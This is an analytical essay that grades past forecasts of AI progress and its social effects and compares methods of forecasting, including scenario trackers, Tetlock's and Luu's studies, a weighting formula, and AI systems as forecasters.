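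Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's in February 2026, and raised this to about 75% in July after more data came in. If the pace stayed constant, an event that the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen in about May 2028 at 65% or December 2027 at 75%. Grading their own predictions could have made them generous, but they chose the less flattering of two methods. They averaged within categories first, whereas averaging the individual predictions directly would have given 75% in February.

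The scenario's detailed predictions varied in accuracy. It predicted that the best model would fix 85% of the software faults in a standard test by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached a yearly rate of about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, while the company's value reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The length of programming tasks that models can complete grew either slightly faster than the scenario predicted or at two-thirds of the predicted pace, depending on whether one uses the intended forecast or the published graph, which contained a mistake.

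*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) made a broader comparison, covering 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the general public expected the least progress and had the largest errors. AI experts were closer but still underestimated the pace. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

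Many of his figures come from a Forecasting Research Institute panel that he joined in August 2025. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He predicted a score of 23% on a set of hard programming contests by the end of 2026, above the average for every group, but models reached 53% a year early. Most panellists expected models to reliably complete software tasks that take a person three hours by the end of 2026. Models reached that length in April.

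The AI Digest's readers, answering around the start of 2025, expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of that year and were almost exactly right. Most of the panel, answering in August with months of extra evidence, expected less than Todd's 32% by the end of the following year. A self-selected crowd of enthusiasts therefore did better on this test than a panel that included proven forecasters. The crowd had near-misses in both directions, so it was not simply guessing high on everything, but one test is a small sample.

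Forecasters with excellent records have continued to underestimate AI progress. Cotra came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take an expert 24 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a model released within weeks was already at about 12 hours, up from five. The measurement is very uncertain (plausibly 5 to 66 hours), but by March she considered her forecast much too conservative. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026*, she writes that she decided that summer that this forecast had failed too, then found the question more ambiguous than she had assumed.

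### Too much or too little

Todd's conclusion seems to contradict Jessica Taylor's finding that most predictions about 2025 overestimated AI. Of the 12 claims in her *2025 in AI predictions* that came due that year, nine were overestimates and only one, her own about the word puzzle, was an underestimate.

Taylor's and Todd's findings differ partly because Taylor collected striking claims, while Todd relied largely on panels whose members all answered the same questions. They also agree more than their headlines suggest, since Taylor's list includes Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, and Todd too found that company leaders were early.

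How each of them scores predictions also matters. Aidan McLau's claim that an OpenAI model would probably solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 counts as an overestimate on Taylor's list. The median researcher's estimate for the same kind of achievement, made within weeks of McLau's, was 2054, and it counts as an underestimate in Todd's article. The achievement came in September 2026, so McLau was less than a year too early and the median researcher was almost 28 years too late, but a list of true and false verdicts shows only that McLau was wrong.

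Todd's method has the opposite bias, because he was writing in October about forecasts for the end of December. Events can prove a forecast too low months before the deadline, but they can't prove it too high until the last day. His own guess that the leading AI companies would be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high, but nobody could show that in October. This bias cannot account for a miss as large as 32% against 94%, though it may make overly optimistic forecasters seem rarer than they were.

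The remaining difference comes from what people were predicting. Metaculus ran 111 questions on AI progress, commissioned in 2019, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. Taken together, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low, but forecasters underestimated test scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, though that could have been chance. Overall, they did only a little better than someone who spread the probability evenly over the possible range, and worse than Metaculus usually does on questions that ask for a number.

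Prieto warns against reading too much into this pattern, because the computing questions partly measured supercomputers that have little to do with AI, and most of the forecasts came due before ChatGPT or soon after it. Later evidence still fits the pattern. Taylor's failed claims include one that an AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. The AI Digest's readers overestimated public concern. Todd reports that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by 2026. Overall, forecasts of test scores were usually too low, and predictions of upheaval usually overstated it.

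Revenue is the main exception. It measures what customers pay rather than how models perform on tests, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. Superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a yearly rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. Companies can evidently spend heavily on a technology well before it changes how many people they employ.

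### Accuracy and fear of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants in the 2022 tournament into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 settled questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risk of various disasters by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, so the organisers could not use short-range accuracy, as they had hoped, to judge whose views about human extinction deserved more trust.

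With 169 people, a correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.15, so the data rule out a strong link but not a weak one. Luck also affects scores on 38 questions, which would make any real link look weaker. Many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may not indicate skill at judging whether people can control a superintelligent machine.

The AI Digest survey, which asked only about AI, had a similar result. People who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 were slightly less accurate than people who expected it later, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

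Given this result, neither superforecasters' record in other fields nor their failure to foresee an Olympiad gold medal shows whether their generally low estimates of the danger from AI are right.

The next large batch of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the likelihood ratio will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

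## Which ways of reasoning did better

People in the same group reason in different ways, so group scores do not explain why one group forecast better than another. Sorting claims by how people reached them comes closer to explaining the difference. The table counts the verdicts on 48 claims from 2023, each based mainly on one of six methods of reasoning.

| Method | Security weaknesses | Misinformation | Jobs | Misuse and agents | Speed of progress |
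|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated mechanism | 3 held up, 2 open | 2 held up, 1 partly, 1 failed, 1 cannot be scored | – | 2 held up, 1 open, 1 cannot be scored | 1 failed |
| Trend extrapolation | – | – | – | 1 partly, 1 cannot be scored | 1 held up, 3 open, 1 cannot be scored |
| Job exposure | – | – | 1 open, 2 cannot be scored | – | – |
| Base rates and analogy | – | 1 held up | 1 open | – | 1 failed, 2 open |
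| Insiders' statements | 2 cannot be scored | – | 3 open | – | 1 held up, 1 partly, 1 open |
| Theoretical argument | 1 open | 3 open | 1 open | 1 failed, 1 open, 1 cannot be scored | 1 failed, 1 open |

Only 18 of the 48 have a result so far. Ten held up, three partly held up and five failed. The table omits people who gave no reasoning, such as Jai Bhavnani on smart contracts and Siqi Chen on a god-like servant, who were both wrong. It also omits Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' ten-step estimate, which mixes several methods. Some placements are debatable. Dario Amodei's biology forecast counts as a trend because he told the Senate he was extrapolating from existing models. He gave no method for his forecast about an hour's conversation, so it counts as an insider's statement. Four of the methods have only two results each, so moving one claim can change a row completely.

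### How each method works and where it goes wrong

Forecasters who argue from a demonstrated mechanism show that something works once and predict that it will keep working or spread. Greshake's team did this with prompt injection, and Europol with phishing. Seven of the ten such claims with a result held up, the best record in the table, but claims of this kind were also the easiest, since several described things people could already do in early 2023. The typical error is to predict one consequence too many. Gary Marcus, for example, reasoned from endless fake stories to a wrecked election.

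A demonstrated failure is a weaker guide to what models will be able to do than a demonstrated ability. A model that has written one phishing email can write another, but a model that fails a word puzzle may solve it after more training. Jessica Taylor's forecast went wrong for this reason. Prompt injection is a failure that lasted, because it comes from the way models take in text and extra skill does not remove it.

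Trend extrapolation means measuring a past rate of change and assuming it will continue. Jacob Steinhardt's prediction about proving theorems came true four years early, and the evidence so far strongly favors his two unresolved claims. Robin Hanson also extrapolated to reach his estimate of "centuries", but he used researchers' impressions of how far their fields had come, whereas Steinhardt mostly used test scores and computing power. The usual mistakes in extrapolation are to continue a poorly measured trend or to misjudge a change of pace. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reported that AI coding agents had improved faster than it expected over a few months. It still considered the length of the coding tasks that models can complete the best single piece of evidence for when AI will automate coding.

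Job exposure estimates can't be scored as successes or failures because they were not forecasts of job losses. Readers who treated them as forecasts were mistaken.

A forecaster who uses base rates asks how often similar things have happened before, or looks for a close precedent. The forecast's accuracy depends heavily on what the forecaster counts as similar. Comparing AI with all new technologies led Bryan Caplan to misjudge how well it would do on his exams. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were mostly right about AI propaganda, which they compared with earlier propaganda.

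Insiders know about unpublished results and control some of what they predict. Their typical error is to treat a plan as an outcome. In August 2026 AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarised an Ars Technica report that Meta had dropped a plan to reorganise around AI agents and cut some teams by 60%. IBM and BT could change their plans too. Insiders' predictions about what their products will do are often too vague to score, as were Mustafa Suleyman's and Sam Altman's predictions about hallucinations.

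Theoretical arguments start from how a system must behave. None of the ten has held up, partly because nearly all lack dates and are therefore hard to settle. The two that failed both treated a temporary condition as permanent. Yann LeCun assumed that agents could not correct their errors, and Brian Chau assumed that developers would find no good substitute for making models larger.

### Fast models and slow societies

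These results suggest that trends and mechanisms predict what models can do, while base rates predict how slowly society changes. Caplan is the clearest example because he took the same sceptical approach to both kinds of question. He was quickly wrong about how well a model would do in an exam, but he will probably win his bet that world output will not jump by 30% in a year.

*Grading my 2024 AI predictions* reports a similar experience. The writer marked six predictions as wrong. Five were about how people and companies would respond, including protests by artists and a 25% rise in the speed of office work, and one was about a model's skill. The writer concluded that test scores had risen quickly while effects on the world came more slowly than expected. But the same person made, sorted and graded these predictions.

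The pattern has exceptions on both sides. LeCun and Taylor reasoned from real weaknesses in the 2023 models and underestimated their successors, and Hanson extrapolated to an estimate that now looks far too slow. On the social side, spending on AI-generated political advertisements in the United States rose sharply between the 2024 and 2026 campaigns, so a forecast that used the 2024 campaign as a base rate would have been too low. Superforecasters also greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue, and many Danish workers began using chatbots without encouragement from their employers.

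In all these fast social changes, one buyer, campaign or worker could act without waiting for anyone else. Mass unemployment, a jump in economic growth or a swung election would require many people to change what they do. It may therefore be more useful to ask how many separate decisions an outcome depends on than whether it is technical or social. This explanation was devised after the exceptions were known, so it naturally fits them. It does not fit every case, since a criminal can act alone, yet the number of software flaws that attackers exploit has grown much less than models' hacking abilities.

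### Tetlock's experts

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, ran the best-known study of expert forecasting for almost 20 years. About 280 people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists and journalists, made some 28,000 predictions. Collins explains the method in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the experts divided ten points among the outcomes. Tetlock measured calibration and discrimination. A person is well calibrated if events they rate at 10% happen about 10% of the time. Discrimination is better when a person gives high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to events that don't.

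Dan Gardner and Tetlock report in Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011) that the average expert did only slightly better than someone who gave all three outcomes equal chances, and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did best. Experts were no better in their own specialities than outside them. Their accuracy depended instead on their style of thinking. "Foxes", who drew on many sources and methods, did better than "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything. When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

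Caplan objected that Tetlock asked only hard questions. Nobody could earn credit for knowing that an economy would not grow by a million per cent, so random guessing looked better than it would in ordinary life. Untrained students at Berkeley did far worse than the experts, which supports this objection. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Gardner and Tetlock summarise a different defence of the hedgehogs by the economist John Cochrane. He thought hedgehogs were best at conditional forecasts, about what will follow if something else happens, and the study did not test those. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* mentions another gap, which is that there were no amateurs with known forecasting skill at that time to compare with the experts.

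The success of predicting "more of the same" does not carry over directly to AI. In politics, it usually meant predicting that a government would stay in office or that growth would remain about average. For AI test scores, it could mean predicting either that scores would stay the same or that they would keep rising at the same rate, which implied a great deal of progress.

Tetlock's later work, which produced the superforecasters, tested the narrower skill of short-range forecasting. Its tournament, held from 2011 to 2015, mostly used questions that required forecasts between a month and a year ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, therefore considered superforecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions about AI.

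Tetlock also found that detailed scenarios can inflate probability estimates. He asked experts whether Canada would break up, then had them estimate the probability of many scenarios with different election results and economic conditions. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58, and the foxes' totals averaged 2.09. Each scenario seemed plausible once someone had described it. A vivid account of how AI might cause a disaster could likewise lead readers to overestimate its probability.

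### Luu's futurists

In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu graded the predictions of well-known futurists, starting from a list on Wikipedia. He judged the predictions as worded and counted near misses as wrong. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Others were too vague to score, or had made too few predictions that had come due.

All three had relied heavily on exponential trends. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. Luu found that it was actually rising by about 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, so Kurzweil started from too high a rate and then assumed that it would accelerate. Dixon was roughly right that telephone lines would get cheaper, but he wrongly concluded that homes would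 have many of them, when people bought mobile phones instead. As with job exposure, a correct forecast about technology led to a wrong one about what people would do with it.

Luu found that better forecasters knew their subjects in depth and studied their own mistakes. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, got the equivalent of 4.5 out of 9 predictions right. But Luu says he chose the accurate forecasters from memory, after everyone on the original list had done badly. People tend to remember forecasters who turned out to be right, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the futurists' low scores.

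Luu's strict grading is also open to dispute. Yegge would score seven or eight out of nine if a prediction only had to be right about the direction of change. A supporter of Kurzweil claimed 86% accuracy by counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and 12 more as "essentially correct". Luu checked the list this supporter cited and accepted only four of the 59 predictions he could rate. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, judged futurists more favorably, relying partly on ratings by volunteers. Luu replied that only three of the 105 predictions in one of these sets had an average rating that rounded to "true". Generous grading made less difference in the State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, which graded 69 of the report's own yearly forecasts and found 48% right, or 57% with half credit for partial successes.

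Scoring people by the percentage of their predictions that were correct also rewards caution. Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets when Luu wrote, mostly by betting against people with extreme views. Luu pointed out that someone who uses this strategy will never predict a big change until it is already very likely. Less than a year later, Caplan made the bet on his exams that he now expects to lose.

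### Armstrong and Sotala's database

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) also sorted predictions by method. Its database held 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates often differed by 50 years. About a third of the predictions placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. The time between the forecast and the predicted date was much the same for the 15 predictions that had already failed.

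Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a mistake. Katja Grace explained in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* (2016) that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so some people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Armstrong's new analysis found that 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on general AI were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that predictions may be biased towards early dates because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to appear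 in print.

Grace noticed that Kurzweil gave nearly the same date whether or not he mentioned computer hardware. Forecasters may decide on a date first and then choose a method to justify it. If so, a method's good record partly reflects the judgement of the people who used it.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that comes from steady work, which people can predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof in November 2026, according to a report in The Verge listed by AI Forecast Ledger.

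### From scores to weights

A reader can turn a record like this into weights for each method. The weights should start equal and change only with scores on the same kind of question, since success with test scores reveals little about unemployment. They should also stay close to equal when there are few independent outcomes. One formula does all of this:

w = g^m / (sum of g^m over all the methods)

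Here w is a method's weight, and g is the typical probability it gave to what actually happened, calculated by multiplying those probabilities across n past questions and taking the nth root. The n questions amount to m independent outcomes. If m is 0, all the weights are equal.

The numbers in this example are invented. Three methods have each answered six questions about test scores, and a reader wants to know how likely a model is to pass a new test next year.

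| Method | Typical probability (g) | Weight if m = 0 | Weight if m = 2 | Weight if m = 6 | Chance of passing the new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 60% | 33% | 51% | 74% | 80% |
| Mechanism | 50% | 33% | 36% | 25% | 60% |
| Base rate | 30% | 33% | 13% | 1% | 20% |
| Weighted average | – | – | – | – | 53%, 65% or 74% |

The weighted average depends on m, the number of independent tests. It is 53% if m is 0, 65% if m is 2 and 74% if m is 6. Treating the six questions as fully independent gives the base-rate method almost no weight. But if one new kind of model raised all six scores, the questions amount to only one or two tests, and 65% is more reasonable than 74%. Nobody can measure m exactly, but a practical way to estimate it is to count the separate causes behind the outcomes, not the questions.

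The median of the three forecasts is 60%. It does not depend on m, and one absurd forecast can hardly change it. If the base-rate method had given 1% instead of 20%, the average for m = 2 would have fallen to 63%, but the median would have stayed at 60%. With so few results from 2023, the median is the better choice, and the weights are mainly useful for deciding which methods to include.

Earlier research supports combining forecasts. Collins reports that the average of Tetlock's hedgehogs was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors partly cancelled out. But adding more forecasts does not always help. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus tournament between AI forecasting programs and professional human forecasters. A team of the ten best programs finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, while a team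 of all 274 finished 12.08 points behind.

### Interests, luck and the next change

Insiders' predictions deserve some weight, because company leaders have recently been closer to the truth about AI progress than superforecasters. People who sell AI do benefit when others expect a lot from it. In November 2026 Anthropic's seven founders made nearly $2 billion by selling shares when the company went public, according to a TechCrunch report listed by AI Forecast Ledger. But a bias in a known direction is fairly easy to correct, and critics have an incentive too, since they have reputations to protect. Inside knowledge does not guarantee accuracy. Luu credits it for Microsoft's good forecasts about the internet in the 1990s, but notes that Steve Ballmer, who later led the company, saw no chance of the iPhone winning a significant share of the market.

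A more serious problem is that the whole record comes from one technology during one period of fast progress. If that progress had stalled in 2024, Chau would look wise and Steinhardt rash, although neither would have reasoned any differently. Armstrong and Sotala proposed checking for this by asking whether a forecast would still have worked if history had gone slightly differently. If developers had discovered reasoning models two years later, Steinhardt might still have been right, because his deadline is 2030 and models reached much of what he described by 2026. Caplan would still have been wrong to expect a C in 2023, because GPT-4 got its A before reasoning models existed. Amodei's biology forecast might have failed, because its margin was only a few months.

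A method can also stop working. Luu found that the writer Alvin Toffler tended to pick out trends, such as the rising speed of travel, just before they ended. Gardner and Tetlock cite Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund whose models worked well until they suddenly failed. Assuming a trend will continue is safer if the forecaster can explain what drives it and what would stop it. The risk that a trend will end is another reason to keep at least one method that doesn't rely on trends. It also makes sense to lower m when conditions change, because old scores are then a weaker guide to the next question.

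### AI systems as forecasters

By mid-2026 AI systems had roughly matched the best human forecasters on standard questions, such as who will win an election. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the institute could no longer distinguish several systems from superforecasters by accuracy. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Wilson's tournament, which used current human forecasts, also found no significant difference, although people had led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program.

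These systems are also cheap and fast. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reports that one system took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Its estimate was 7%, a rival system's was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but the three estimates are not independent evidence if they all relied on the same published research.

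AI forecasters' skill may not extend to questions like those of 2023. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks their main advantage is that they can research base rates for almost every part of a question (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). That should help with slow social changes, but base rates have been a poor guide to AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published its solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in September.

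Many of the 2023 warnings were also conditional, such as Amodei's warning about biological attacks if nobody installed safeguards. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Its researchers are now testing AI systems on a computer strategy game, because they can replay a game with one change and see what difference it makes.

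Nobody can fairly test today's systems on the 2023 questions, because their training data probably includes the answers. Researchers could instead record the systems' forecasts and reasoning now, on questions that can be answered in 2030, and score both then.
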